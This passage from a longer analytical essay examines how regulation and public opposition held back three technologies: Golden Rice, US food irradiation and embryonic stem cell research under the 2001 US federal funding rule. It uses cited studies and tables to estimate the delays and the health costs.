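The main rival account comes from the anthropologist Glenn Davis Stone and the development researcher Dominic Glover. In *Disembedding grain* (2016), they place Golden Rice in the history of Philippine rice farming, where new seed has to compete with high-yielding modern varieties. According to *Genetically modified Golden Rice falls short on lifesaving promises*, a press release from Stone's university, WashU, researchers were still struggling to make beta-carotene varieties yield as well as ordinary ones. In a comment reproduced in the Genetic Literacy Project's *Anti-GMO activists can't be blamed for Golden Rice's unfulfilled promise* (2016), Stone said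 the rice "simply has not been successful in test plots". Activists destroyed one Philippine plot in 2013, but Stone doubts that this mattered much.

Stone had made the same case in 2015 in an essay republished by the Food Revolution Network. He wrote that nobody had yet applied for approval and that people at IRRI expected breeding to take another three to five years. Because IRRI was developing the rice, that forecast is strong evidence that it was not ready in 2015, let alone 2002. The forecast was about right, or slightly pessimistic, since Bangladesh's rice institute applied for approval at the end of 2017, after trials that began in 2015. The Daily Observer reported that the institute's tests of a Golden Rice version of a widely grown variety found no new farming problems. Critics cited by GMWatch still called the rice unready after thirty years of work, but by then the evidence for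 that was much weaker.

Supporters of the rice reply that regulation slowed the breeding. Wesseler and Zilberman call regulation the major stumbling block and say that patents did not hold the project up. One of their examples is marker genes, which help researchers find the cells that have taken up new DNA. Regulators prefer developers to remove the ones that confer antibiotic resistance, although researchers have found no danger in them, and removing them takes substantial time.

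Approval rules can also slow breeding. Regulators assess each insertion of a gene separately, because the same gene can behave differently depending on where it lands in the plant's DNA. Safety data for one insertion are therefore of little use in assessing another, so developers have a strong reason to pick one early. If it lowers yields, as GR2R did, they lose years. With cheap and easy field trials, breeders could have grown plants with many different insertions side by side and dropped the bad ones sooner. They would plausibly have succeeded earlier, but nobody can say by how much.

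Opposition also took up the breeders' time. In AgWeb's *Golden Rice Separates Reason, Radicalism*, Ebron, speaking for the breeding project, cites both yields and opposition, saying that matching conventional yields "takes considerable time and resources" and that answering activists takes time away from research. The Genetic Literacy Project, which supports GM crops, points out that Stone and Glover's article did not conclude that activists were blameless, though campaigners cited it that way after 107 Nobel laureates criticised Greenpeace in June 2016.

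### Dividing up the 27 years

The table below divides the time since 2000 by what was most likely keeping Golden Rice from Filipino farmers. The lengths of the periods are factual, but dividing each period among causes required judgement.

| Period | Length | Most likely obstacle | How sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2005 | 5 years | Too little beta-carotene in the grain | Fairly sure |
| 2005–February 2017 | 12 years | Breeding for 7 to 10 years, approval rules for 2 to 5 | Unsure |
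| February 2017–July 2021 | 4½ years | Approval rules for about 3 years, field trials for the rest | Fairly sure |
| July 2021–April 2024 | 2¾ years | Registering and spreading the seed | Moderately sure |
| Since April 2024 | Over 2½ years | The opponents' lawsuit | Very sure |

In total, science accounts for roughly 14 to 16 years, approval rules for 5 to 8, and the lawsuit for more than two and a half. For 2005 to 2017, the lower figure for approval rules includes time for the data that only GM crops need and the months when the Philippines had to rewrite its regulations. The higher figure adds about three years that breeders might have saved if they could have tested more insertions in the field.

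The years from 2017 to 2021 are easier to judge because the dates are on record. PhilRice waited 27 months for permission to begin field trials, while an evaluation under current Philippine rules takes 35 to 40 working days. The government held two meetings with objectors in that time, but the court's account does not show whether the protests or ordinary slowness held up the permit.

Bangladesh's experience suggests that an application can stall without a court order. The Business Standard's *Despite opposition, GMO may be the way forward* reports that Golden Rice was still awaiting approval there in May 2024, more than six years after the application. According to an Alliance for Science account published by Banglanews24, officials slowed the process by asking for comments from agencies with no formal part in it. *Golden Rice in the Philippines*, by the campaign group GRAIN, praised Bangladesh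 for taking its time. Bangladeshi farmers were already growing Bt aubergine, so officials there did not fear every GM crop.

The share of Golden Rice's delay due to opposition depends on how much opposition is to blame for the approval rules. If none of the approval time is included, only the lawsuit counts, at about a tenth of the 27 years. If all of it is included, the total is roughly 8 to 11 years, or 30 to 40 percent. The true share is probably in between, because a calmer public would still have wanted new foods checked, but perhaps with fewer stages and less hesitation. Some of the opposition also had causes other than fear of danger, as the objectors of 2017 complained of secrecy and a lack of consultation as well as missing risk studies.

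This split implies a much smaller loss for India between 2002 and 2012 than Wesseler and Zilberman calculated. If approval rules caused one to three years of that decade's delay, the undiscounted loss is about 200,000 to 600,000 life years instead of 2.04 million. Their estimate stops in 2012, however, and refusing to approve finished rice would do more damage than rules that slowed its breeding. If varieties suited to Indian farms could have been ready by about 2017, which is uncertain, each further year of refusal would eventually lead to the loss of around 204,000 life years under their assumptions.

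Wesseler and Zilberman cite a 2004 estimate that Golden Rice would bring the Philippines net benefits of $16 million to $88 million a year. At that rate, a halt of just over two and a half years would cost about $40 million to $230 million before discounting. Most of the loss would come in later years, because the rice would spread more slowly than it otherwise would have. They think the yearly estimate is too low because it counts only direct health effects. By 2016, however, the Philippines had greatly reduced vitamin A deficiency by other means, which left less for Golden Rice to prevent.

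## Why irradiated food is legal but rarely sold

Approval rules and courts were the main obstacles for GM crops, but irradiated food won approval and still mostly failed to reach the shops. American rules have let companies irradiate chicken since the early 1990s and red meat since 2000, yet in 2011 irradiated beef made up less than a tenth of one percent of the American beef market, according to Food Safety News' *Is It Time to Accept Food Irradiation?*. Meat companies and supermarkets decided whether to sell irradiated food. Most expected shoppers to refuse it and did not offer it, so shoppers had little chance to get used to it.

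### How irradiation kills microbes

Gamma rays, X-rays and electron beams carry enough energy to knock electrons off atoms. This breaks a microbe's DNA, both directly and by splitting water molecules into reactive fragments that attack it, so the microbe can no longer reproduce. Organisms with large DNA molecules are easier to damage, so a dose of less than 0.1 kilograys (kGy) kills insects and stops potatoes from sprouting. Most harmful bacteria require 1.5 to 4.5 kGy, and bacterial spores require at least 10 kGy.

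In *Food Safety and Irradiation* (2001), Tauxe, an epidemiologist at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), explains these doses using the D-dose, the amount of radiation that kills 90 percent of a given microbe. Each further D-dose kills 90 percent of the survivors. For E. coli O157, a strain that can cause kidney failure, the D-dose is about 0.3 kGy in refrigerated food, so 1.5 kGy, or five D-doses, cuts a million bacteria to about ten. Salmonella has a D-dose of 0.7 kGy, so the same reduction takes 3.5 kGy. Both doses are under the US limit of 4.5 kGy for fresh meat.

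The treatment does not make food radioactive, because the rays act on electrons and have too little energy to make atomic nuclei unstable to any meaningful degree. The usual gamma source, cobalt-60, stays sealed and never touches the food, and electron-beam and X-ray machines contain no radioactive material. People still confuse irradiation with radioactive contamination. In 2025 American companies recalled Indonesian shrimp that contained traces of radioactive caesium, probably from scrap-metal recycling. Ablan, Horr and colleagues (2026), in *Food Irradiation Today*, note that a US senator said eating it could make people look like the creature in *Alien*. Nobody had irradiated the shrimp, and its radioactivity was about a twentieth of the official safety limit.

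In 1980 an expert committee of the World Health Organization and two other UN bodies found no toxic hazard in food irradiated at up to 10 kGy. A later UN study group concluded that food irradiated at any dose is safe as long as it is still fit to eat (Maherani, Hossain and colleagues, 2016, *World Market Development and Consumer Acceptance of Irradiation Technology*). The evidence includes trials that fed irradiated food to several generations of animals. Irradiation destroys some vitamins, mainly thiamine, but the loss is too small to matter in an ordinary diet.

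Opponents never accepted that irradiated food was safe. Food & Water Watch's campaign report *Food Irradiation* (2006) warned of toxic and nutritional risks. Some critics pointed to compounds such as 2-dodecylcyclobutanone, which forms when fat is irradiated. Safety reviewers judged the amounts too small to hurt anyone.

### Approval one food at a time

A 1958 American law classed the process of irradiation as a food additive, so companies may not irradiate any food until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves that particular use. Meat and poultry also need approval from the Department of Agriculture (USDA).

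| Year | Food | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 1963 | Wheat flour | Kill insects |
| 1964 | Potatoes | Prevent sprouting |
| 1986 | Pork | Kill the worms that cause trichinosis |
| 1986 | Fruit, vegetables | Kill insects, extend shelf life |
| 1986 | Herbs, spices | Kill microbes |
| 1990 (FDA), 1992 (USDA) | Poultry | Kill bacteria |
| 1997 (FDA), 2000 (USDA) | Red meat | Kill bacteria |
| 2008 | Spinach, iceberg lettuce | Kill bacteria |

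Some of the delay came from the approval process. After undercooked hamburgers from a restaurant chain killed four children in 1993, a company petitioned the FDA in 1995 to allow the irradiation of meat. The FDA took two years to agree, according to Loaharanu's *Rising Calls for Food Safety* (2001). The USDA did not issue its own rules until December 1999, and they took effect in February 2000.

The label became the more lasting burden. Shops must mark irradiated food with the Radura, a flower-like symbol, and the words "treated with radiation" or "treated by irradiation". A product that merely contains an irradiated ingredient normally does not need this label. Producers cannot sell irradiated food as organic.

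The European Union's common list of foods approved for irradiation, from 1999, covers only dried herbs, spices and vegetable seasonings. Some member states also permit other foods under their own older approvals, including frog legs and raw-milk Camembert. The EU requires a label even when the irradiated ingredient is a small amount of pepper in a ready meal.

Spices allow a rough test of what that label does. In 1991 the EU banned ethylene oxide, a gas used to clean spices, because of concerns about cancer and worker safety. This should have pushed European companies towards irradiation. But Loaharanu, who worked for the International Atomic Energy Agency, which promotes irradiation, reports that their use of it stopped growing in the mid-1990s because they preferred costlier and less effective methods that needed no label. American companies, which did not have to mention irradiated spices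 on the label of a soup or sausage, used the process more and more. *Food Irradiation* (2000), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, put the American total at 95 million pounds in 1999, about 10 percent of consumption. Eustice and Bruhn's *Consumer Acceptance and Marketing of Irradiated Foods* (2013) put it at about 175 million pounds, or a third. Other differences between the two markets may have contributed, but the European companies had the stronger reason to irradiate, so the label is the most likely explanation.

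### Why meat companies and supermarkets held back

During the 1950s and 1960s many people expected irradiated food to go on general sale soon. Organised opposition formed in the 1980s, when the FDA began approving more uses. The agency's biggest batch of approvals came in 1986, the year of the Chernobyl accident. Campaigners questioned whether the food was wholesome, warned of accidents at irradiation plants and objected to the nuclear industry's part in promoting the process. Food & Water, a Vermont group, led protests against the first American plant built to irradiate food commercially, which opened in Mulberry, Florida, in 1992.

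Some opponents objected to irradiation without thinking it dangerous. Carol Tucker-Foreman of the Consumer Federation of America argued that companies would use it to make up for dirty slaughterhouses, and coined the line "Irradiated poop won't make you sick, but it's still poop." Proving that irradiated food is safe does not answer this objection. Critics of milk pasteurisation made a similar argument a century ago. According to Tauxe, American health officials addressed their concern by allowing dairies to pasteurise only milk that had passed a cleanliness grade.

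Fear of shoppers' reactions clearly influenced companies. The USDA Economic Research Service's *Consumer Acceptance of Irradiated Meat and Poultry Products* attributes manufacturers' slow adoption partly to a belief that few people would buy irradiated products. It concluded that a survey had confirmed this belief, because only half of adults were willing to buy irradiated beef or chicken and only a quarter would pay extra. Half of all adults would be a large market for most new products, but a supermarket that sold one ordinary kind of mince to everybody had reason not to change it when the other half might not buy it.

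Two experiments that Eustice and Bruhn describe suggest that companies had reason to worry about campaigners. In the first, 87 people each received an ordinary pork sandwich and could bid their own money to swap it for an irradiated one. About 60 percent bid after reading a neutral description. That share then rose to nearly 90 percent among those who read only a favourable leaflet, and fell to between 10 and 15 percent among those who read only a leaflet from Food & Water. Among those who read both, it fell by about 20 percentage points, and only one person in 50 raised a bid.

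In the second experiment, 96 people read a USDA brochure, then chose and paid for chicken breasts, and 79 percent bought irradiated ones. The researchers then showed them the hostile leaflet and asked what they would buy if they could choose again, and only 43 percent picked irradiated chicken. After a television report that criticised the campaigners and a point-by-point rebuttal from the researchers, the figure rose to 82 percent. Eustice, who worked for a beef producers' council, and Bruhn read this as proof that honest information restores confidence. That may be so in a laboratory, but shops can't show every customer a television report. The later choices were also hypothetical, and people may have given the answer the researchers seemed to want.

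Companies also had commercial reasons to hold back that were unrelated to fear of radiation. A shop that advertises one burger as free of deadly bacteria invites questions about the burgers next to it, and American dairies had once resisted pasteurised milk for the same reason. Loaharanu writes that no company chose to irradiate poultry after this was approved, mainly because there was no incentive. Companies could legally go on selling raw chicken that carried Salmonella. In 1994, however, USDA declared ground beef containing E. coli O157 to be adulterated, which made it illegal to sell. Irradiation made its first real commercial progress in ground beef, which suggests that companies' decisions depended on the law as well as the public mood.

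The feared backlash was mild where companies did sell irradiated meat. Irradiated ground beef went on sale in Minnesota in May 2000 and soon spread to about 20 states. Omaha Steaks, a mail-order butcher, has irradiated all its ground beef since 2000 and has built its own X-ray plant to do it. Around 2011, Americans bought about 15 to 18 million pounds of irradiated beef and poultry a year, and sales had been steady for some time. These sellers chose to offer irradiated meat and often had loyal customers, so their experience is a weaker guide to what would happen at an ordinary supermarket that campaigners targeted, as they did the British chains that dropped GM food.

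### What people say and what they buy

Loaharanu reports trials in which clearly labelled irradiated food outsold the ordinary kind by 11 to 1 for a Thai fermented pork sausage in 1986, 13 to 1 for Hawaiian papaya in California in 1987, and at least 10 to 1 for Florida strawberries in the Chicago area from 1992. In the fruit trials, shoppers could see the benefit. The irradiated strawberries stayed fresh for up to two weeks, while untreated ones began to spoil within days, and hot-water treatment had left the competing papayas in worse condition. Shoppers can't see whether a packet of beef contains E. coli, so the fruit results probably overstate the appeal of irradiated meat.

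For *Focus Groups Exploring U.S. Adults’ Knowledge, Attitudes, and Practices Related to Irradiation*, Ablan, Low and colleagues (2023) held seven online discussions in March 2021 with 56 Americans, most of whom did not know what irradiation was. After hearing a favourable description of it, participants chose between pictures of irradiated and ordinary ground beef in five scenarios that varied the price and packaging.

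| What differed | What most participants chose |
|---|---|
| Nothing except irradiation | Ordinary beef |
| Irradiated beef 20 percent cheaper | Irradiated beef |
| Irradiated beef 20 percent dearer | Ordinary beef |
| Irradiated beef in a tray, ordinary beef in a plastic tube | Irradiated beef |
| Irradiated beef in a tube, ordinary beef in a tray | Ordinary beef |

Most participants' dislike was weak enough for a discount or a familiar tray to overcome it, but a few refused irradiated beef at any price. In an earlier study for the beef industry, about 15 percent of participants rejected burgers labelled as irradiated, even when the researchers had secretly left them untreated. Fifty-six paid volunteers making imaginary purchases can't show how common each attitude is among the public, but most participants' reluctance was much milder than dread.

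In larger CDC surveys in 2022, Ablan, Horr and colleagues report, about 40 percent of respondents were likely to buy irradiated ground beef, chicken or leafy greens, and just over a fifth were unlikely to. At least half did not know where to buy irradiated food. Twenty-five percent of those aged 18 to 29 thought that irradiation makes food radioactive, compared with 4 percent of those over 65. Ablan, Robyn and Marshall report in *Exploring Consumer Knowledge, Attitudes, and Practices Around Food Irradiation* that, among people who already knew something about irradiation, 56 percent of those who thought ground beef was likely to carry germs would consider buying it irradiated, compared with 35 percent of those who did not.

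*Review reveals growing support for food irradiation* (Whitworth, 2025) summarises a review of 27 studies covering 24,474 people in 15 countries. Acceptance rose from 33 percent in 1992 to 67 percent in 2024, and refusal to buy fell from 19 to 16 percent. The trend is less solid than it looks because the studies come from different countries in different years, and the reviewers took the highest acceptance rate in each study, often measured after participants had learned about the benefits. Refusal averaged 36 percent across all the studies, well above both 19 and 16 percent. Studies with high acceptance did not have noticeably lower refusal. Many people seem content for shops to sell irradiated food but unwilling to buy it themselves.

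Even the least favorable of these surveys implies that far more shoppers would buy irradiated beef than its tiny share of the market suggests. Shoppers' dislike can't explain a gap that large, because most of them never had the choice to buy it.

### The collapse of SureBeam

SureBeam, a San Diego company that grew out of the defence contractor Titan, did more than any other company to put irradiated beef on sale, and its failure took that beef off the shelves. It opened an electron-beam plant in Sioux City, Iowa, close to several large meatpackers. Cargill, Tyson and IBP all committed to using its process, according to Food Engineering's *E-Beam Comes to the Heartland*. SureBeam's exclusive contracts once covered 85 percent of American ground beef production capacity, according to the Institute of Food Technologists article *Food Irradiation Future Still Bright*.

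The contracts required meat companies to use SureBeam for any irradiation they did, but did not require them to irradiate much. SureBeam built or part-owned plants in Illinois, Texas, California, Brazil and Vietnam, but had too little meat to fill them. It closed its plant in Vernon, California, citing an oversupply of capacity (Progressive Grocer, *SureBeam Consolidates Processing Services Business*). In the first quarter of 2003 it lost $6.6 million on sales of $6.1 million (San Diego Reader, *SureBeam's Numbers Spook Investors*).

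SureBeam went into liquidation in January 2004. *SureBeam Leaving Retailers in the Cold* (Vosburgh, 2004) described allegations of mismanagement and a federal investigation. Robertson, writing for the trade site just-food, blamed a dispute among accountants and noted that the few supermarkets selling irradiated beef had lost their only significant supplier. According to IFT's *Food Irradiation Update*, a second irradiator, in Pennsylvania, closed after about 18 months because its parent company left the business, although its meat had sold well enough.

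Public fear probably contributed to the empty plants, since the companies with contracts worried about how shoppers would react. But SureBeam had also built plants for a market that did not yet exist, and it had accounting problems. A more cautious company might have survived on the same sales. Sadex, which took over the Sioux City plant, was still irradiating meat there in 2011.

### Cost, taste and other ways to kill germs

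By then only two American companies specialised in irradiating meat, one in Iowa and one in Florida, and processors elsewhere had to pay to ship their beef there and back. With so few plants, costs were high, so volumes stayed low and nobody had a reason to build more. Meat companies also usually irradiate beef after packing it, so that no new germs get in, but the FDA has not approved the polystyrene foam used in ordinary supermarket trays for irradiation. Irradiated beef therefore tends to come in the plastic tubes that the focus groups disliked.

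Taste is a smaller problem for beef than critics claim. High doses can give fatty meat an odd smell, and irradiation turns egg whites milky and grapefruit mushy. But in a University of Minnesota comparison, tasters liked irradiated and ordinary burgers equally.

Substitutes for irradiation matter more. *Germ Warfare* (Eustice 2009) lists steam, sprays, washes and cattle vaccines among the beef industry's measures against E. coli, none of which requires a label that looks like a warning. The share of ground beef samples testing positive for E. coli O157 has fallen. Thorough cooking also kills the bacteria at no cost to the shopper, although few Americans check the temperature. Salad isn't cooked, which should have made irradiated lettuce attractive. But Eustice and Bruhn found that nobody had used the FDA's 2008 approval of irradiation for lettuce and spinach. They suggest a practical reason,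 which is that packers mix lettuce with carrots and cabbage, and the FDA had not approved those for the same dose.

Products that companies do irradiate routinely help to separate these causes.

| Product | Does the buyer notice a label? | Is there an easy untreated choice? | Use of irradiation in the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandages, surgical implants | Rarely | Rarely | Routine |
| Spices inside other foods | No | Yes | About a third of all spices |
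| Imported mangoes, guavas, papayas | Yes | Often not | 30 to 35 million pounds of fruit and vegetables a year |
| Ground beef | Yes | Yes, and usually cheaper | Under 0.1 percent of beef in 2011 |

Irradiated tropical fruit sells despite its label, so the label alone does not stop sales. American quarantine rules keep out many fruits that might carry insects unless the fruit is treated, and some specialty mangoes can't survive the alternative hot-water treatment, so shoppers can only buy them irradiated. Companies also pay to irradiate spices and medical supplies when they need to, so the process is not too expensive in general. Irradiated beef both carries the label and costs more, and it sits beside ordinary beef that most people consider safe once they have cooked it.

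Dread probably explains a substantial part of irradiated beef's failure, mostly because companies worried about how shoppers might react. Shoppers were only mildly reluctant, but campaigners could make them much more so, and companies had little to gain by testing the market. Even with no fear of radiation, the extra cost and the cheaper substitutes would have kept irradiated beef well short of a majority of the market. Milk pasteurisation succeeded after decades of resistance largely because health officials promoted it and wrote it into milk standards, whereas no American authority ever required anyone to irradiate meat.

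### How many illnesses irradiation could have prevented

Tauxe's calculation is the usual starting point. He assumed that companies irradiate half of all poultry, ground beef, pork and processed meat, and that these foods cause half of the infections from five major germs. Irradiation would then prevent 0.5 × 0.5, or 25 percent, of the infections. The five germs caused about 3.5 million illnesses and 1,600 deaths a year, which gives these results:

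| Germ | Illnesses prevented | Hospital stays prevented | Deaths prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campylobacter | 500,000 | 2,600 | 25 |
| Salmonella | 330,000 | 4,000 | 140 |
| Toxoplasma | 28,000 | 625 | 94 |
| E. coli O157 and similar strains | 23,000 | 700 | 20 |
| Listeria | 625 | 575 | 125 |
| Total | 881,625 | 8,500 | 404 |

(Tauxe's table gives 352 deaths and his text 350, but the column adds up to 404, the figure Eustice and Bruhn use.) The calculation assumes that irradiated meat makes nobody ill and that companies are equally likely to irradiate clean and contaminated meat. It leaves out salad and other raw produce, and including them would add to the benefit.

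Several later findings reduce Tauxe's estimate. CDC's estimate of foodborne illness in the United States has dropped from 76 million cases and 5,000 deaths a year to 48 million and 3,000, mostly because of better methods. If the estimates for the five germs fell in proportion, Tauxe's totals would shrink to about 560,000 illnesses and 240 deaths. His assumption that meat causes half the infections also looks too high for E. coli. Ablan, Low and colleagues cite an estimate that produce causes 64 percent of infections from its dangerous strains, which leaves at most 36 percent for meat. The Listeria deaths come mainly from ready-to-eat meats such as hot dogs, which the FDA had not approved for irradiation when Tauxe wrote and does not appear to have approved since. Leaving out Listeria would cut the deaths by almost a third.

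CDC researchers have since estimated that irradiating half of the ground beef now sold untreated in the United States would prevent about 3,300 E. coli O157 illnesses, 20,300 Salmonella illnesses and eight deaths a year, and save $10 million a year in direct medical costs. These estimates are uncertain, with a range of about 600 to 10,000 for the E. coli illnesses. Most of the benefit Tauxe estimated therefore depends on irradiating chicken, the main source of Campylobacter, and American companies have hardly ever done that.

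He assumed for his calculation that 50 percent of meat would be treated, but nobody has estimated what the share would have been without public dread. The next table applies his formula to smaller shares and scales the results to CDC's current totals.

| Share of meat irradiated | Where the share comes from | Illnesses prevented a year | Deaths prevented a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Tauxe's assumption | 560,000 | 240 |
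| 25% | Adults willing to pay extra in the USDA-cited survey | 280,000 | 120 |
| 12.5% | Sadex president's guess at committed buyers, 10 to 15 percent | 140,000 | 60 |

Some of those shoppers would have stayed away for reasons other than fear, such as price, and the people keenest to buy irradiated meat may already cook it carefully. Dread in the United States thus plausibly causes tens of deaths a year, perhaps somewhat more than a hundred, along with one or two hundred thousand illnesses, most of them a few days of diarrhoea. Selling less irradiated food prevented little harm. Fewer plants meant less cobalt-60 to transport, guard and dispose of, but health agencies have found no illness that people avoided by not eating irradiated food.

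## What funding limits did to embryonic stem cell research

Research on human embryonic stem cells (hESC) was legal in the United States, but from 2001 to 2009 the federal government refused to fund work on any cells obtained after a fixed date. Scientists and newspapers predicted that the country would fall behind. Several teams have since measured whether it did, so the evidence on whether an obstacle slowed the work is better here than in most cases.

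### The cells and the objection

A stem cell can copy itself and produce specialised cells. Adult stem cells, such as those in blood, normally make only the cell types of their own tissue, but embryonic stem cells can become any of the more than 200 types in the body. James Thomson's laboratory at the University of Wisconsin first isolated human embryonic stem cells in 1998, 17 years after other scientists had isolated them from mice. Biologists hoped to use the human cells to study early development and grow replacement tissue for patients.

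To get the cells, a laboratory has to destroy an embryo a few days old, usually one left over from fertility treatment. Opponents regard that embryo as a human life, so their objection is moral rather than a matter of dread. *Public Comment* (2026), from the Charlotte Lozier Institute, an American anti-abortion research group, calls the procedure "the destruction of a human being". Thomson himself said that anyone who was not slightly uncomfortable with the research had not thought about it enough.

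### The rule of August 2001

Since the 1970s, American governments had mostly kept federal money away from embryo research. In 1995 Congress banned federal funding for research that creates or destroys embryos, so Thomson's team used money from Geron, a biotechnology company. Government lawyers later concluded that embryonic stem cells are not embryos, so federal agencies could fund work on cells that others had obtained privately. In August 2000 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, issued guidelines on that basis. According to Powledge's *NIH issues US embryonic stem cell guidelines, at last*, researchers could use only cells from frozen surplus embryos that would otherwise have been discarded. The NIH planned to review the first applications in March 2001, but the new administration of George W. Bush put them on hold.

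On 9 August 2001 Bush announced a compromise under which federal money could pay for research on existing cell lines but not for making or studying new ones. A line is a population of cells from one embryo that laboratories keep growing. Scientists could still make and study new lines with private, state or local money.

How much harm this rule did depends on what it is compared with. Furman, Murray and Stern (2012) point out in *Growing Stem Cells* that Bush's policy released the first federal money ever spent on hESC research, since the Clinton administration had invited applications but made no grants. Scientists therefore had more federal funding than before, but less than the 2000 guidelines had led them to expect.

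Federally funded scientists also got fewer usable cells than the announcement implied. *Differential Impact of Science Policy on Subfields of Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research* (Moon and Cho, 2014) cites a count in which only 21 of the 78 approved lines were fit for research, and scientists actively used only four. Most of the approved lines had grown on mouse cells that contaminated them, so the lines had little value for treating patients. A scientist who worked on newer lines with private money and on approved lines with a federal grant had to run two physically separate laboratories.

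Barack Obama repealed the rule on 9 March 2009. Scientists still cannot use federal money to derive cells from embryos, but they can use it to study newer lines once the NIH adds them to its registry.

### A gap in American research that later closed

Furman and colleagues estimated the effect of the rule by counting citations. They took 16 early hESC papers that a June 2001 NIH report had identified as important, and treated each later paper citing one of them as research building on the breakthrough. They compared citing papers from the United States with those from elsewhere.

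American science was losing ground to other countries in many fields, so researchers needed to compare embryonic stem cell research with a field the rule did not affect. They chose RNA interference, a method of switching off genes. Its breakthrough also came in the United States in 1998, biologists were about as excited by it as by stem cells, and almost no laboratory worked on both. This comparison produced a difference-in-differences estimate with an extra comparison, like the one economists used for GM crop yields.

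Suppose that before the rule, American and foreign scientists each published 100 papers a year on RNA interference and 100 on human embryonic stem cells (hESC). Afterwards, each group publishes 300 a year on RNA interference. Foreign scientists also publish 300 on hESC, but Americans publish only 120. The estimated gap is 60 percent, because 120 is 60 percent below the expected 300, even though American hESC output rose from 100 to 120. The gap measures how far American hESC output fell short of the level expected from the country's record in RNA interference.

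| Period | Estimated American shortfall in hESC research |
|---|---|
| 2001 | 51% |
| 2002–2003 | 59% |
| 2004–2007 | 29% |

Furman and colleagues put the overall shortfall in American output at 35 to 40 percent. The gap was largest in 2003, and by 2007 they could no longer distinguish American from foreign output.

The rule does not easily explain the 2001 figure. Bush announced it in August, and the team estimates that a project takes six months to a year to reach publication, so many of that year's papers came from work that began in 2000. The team attributes the drop to uncertainty after the November 2000 presidential election. But no American scientist lost a federal hESC grant that winter, because none had ever received one. Something else may have widened the gap in 2001 and could have kept widening it in later years.

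The result also depends on the comparison field. When Furman and colleagues compared hESC papers with research on animal and adult stem cells, the American shortfall was significant only in 2002 and 2003. They distrust this comparison because scientists could easily switch from one kind of stem cell to another. But switching should have raised American output on other stem cells and made the hESC gap look larger, and the gap looked smaller. The rule may have discouraged all American stem cell research, since many laboratories used several types of cell together. Or the United States may have been losing ground in stem cells for unrelated reasons, in which case the comparison with RNA interference overstates the rule's effect.

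Over the whole period after the rule, output fell by about 33 percent at the 25 leading American research universities and by about 46 percent at other American institutions. The leading universities almost fully recovered after 2003, while the others never quite did. Harvard set up a stem cell institute in 2004 and had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006, and several of its scientists kept separate laboratories for hESC work. Few universities could raise that much. Papers that Americans wrote with foreign colleagues fell behind only in 2001, while papers by Americans alone were affected more.

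### Countries with tighter laws

Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015) concluded in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* that the funding limits had no significant effect on the total amount of American research on human embryonic stem cells (hESC). They searched the titles and abstracts in a large database, found 1,847 hESC papers from 1999 to 2010, and credited each paper to every country where one of its authors worked. They sorted other countries into 34 with permissive policies and ten that constrained the research, usually by law.

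| Share of the world's papers, 1999–2010 | hESC | Other stem cells | RNA interference (from 1998) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 34% | 29% | 34% |
| Countries with permissive policies | 54% | 43% | 37% |
| Countries with tighter laws | 11% | 28% | 25% |

American scientists had about the same share of hESC papers as of papers in the two comparison fields. Counting from 1980, the American share of other stem cell papers is 31 percent. The countries with tighter laws, including Germany, France, Italy and Japan, did much worse. They contributed to about 200 hESC papers, but would have contributed to roughly 460 to 520 if their share had matched their 25 to 28 percent share of the comparison fields.

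That result depends partly on which countries count as constrained. Vakili and colleagues put Japan in the constrained group, while Moon and Cho put it among the permissive countries. Without Japan, the other nine countries produced about 7 percent of hESC papers, compared with 15 to 19 percent in the other fields, so the shortfall is still more than half. The laws may not explain all of it, because countries chose their own laws and scientists in a country with strong moral objections might have avoided the work anyway. Even so, the contrast with the United States is large. A law that forbids research stops scientists from doing it anywhere in the country, whereas the American rule left them free to find another funder.

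### Why the studies disagree

All these studies found an early lag and a later recovery. They differ over its size mainly because they counted different things.

| | Furman and colleagues | Vakili and colleagues | Moon and Cho |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they counted | Papers citing 16 early hESC papers | Papers about hESC | Papers about hESC, by type of research |
| Years | Up to 2007 | 1999–2010 | 1998–2008 |
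| Main comparison | RNA interference | RNA interference and other stem cells | RNA interference and hESC research overall |
| American result | Large early gap, then recovery | No lasting gap | Gap in making new lines, then recovery |

According to Löser and colleagues, as reported by Moon and Cho, American performance seems to decline if researchers count papers that cite Thomson's 1998 article, but holds up if they count papers whose scientists derived or used human embryonic stem cell lines. A paper can cite Thomson's work without using the cells, for example when it reviews the field or studies mice.

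The choice of years also has a large effect on the results. Of the 1,847 hESC papers Vakili and colleagues counted, only 42 came from the first five years after Thomson's discovery, so the period when Furman and colleagues found the largest gap hardly affects the total. The total also includes 2009 and 2010, and the rule was no longer in force for most of that time. A share calculated over all 12 years can't reveal a three-year setback from a period when few papers were published. Furman and colleagues' yearly estimates are better for finding a temporary slowdown, while Vakili and colleagues' totals are better for judging whether it did lasting damage.

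Comparing American performance with its own past is also inconclusive. Moon and Cho found that the American share of hESC papers rose from 22 percent in 1998–2001 to 31 percent in 2006–2008, while its share of RNA interference papers fell from 47 to 34 percent. This seems to contradict Furman and colleagues, but the 22 percent is based on only 14 American papers.

### Making new cell lines

The rule applied most directly to derivation, the making of new stem cell lines from embryos, which federal money could not support at all. Moon and Cho separated derivation papers from those on turning the cells into particular tissues and those on medical uses. The American share of derivation papers was 25 percent in 1998–2001, 14 percent in 2002–2005 and 27 percent in 2006–2008.

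Those percentages come from two, five and thirty American papers. Americans wrote five of the 36 papers on derivation published worldwide in 2002–2005. If they had matched their share of all hESC papers, about 30 percent, they would have written about 11. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.02), but it is only six papers. The search terms for derivation also included cloning methods and test-tube fertilisation, so some of the papers may not describe new lines.

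American scientists who continued this work did it largely with partners abroad. Of their 37 derivation papers, 26 (70 percent) had a foreign co-author, compared with 23 percent of American papers on RNA interference. Only one of the five derivation papers from 2002–2005 had no foreign co-author. The partners tended to work in countries with more permissive rules, such as the United Kingdom and Israel.

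### What relocation cost

The rule mainly moved the work to private donors, a few states and other countries. Private money came first, since American output began to recover in 2004 and no state paid out grants until New Jersey did in December 2005. California's voters approved $3 billion for stem cell research in 2004, and Connecticut, Illinois and Massachusetts also began funding hESC research in 2005 or 2006. Maryland and New York followed.

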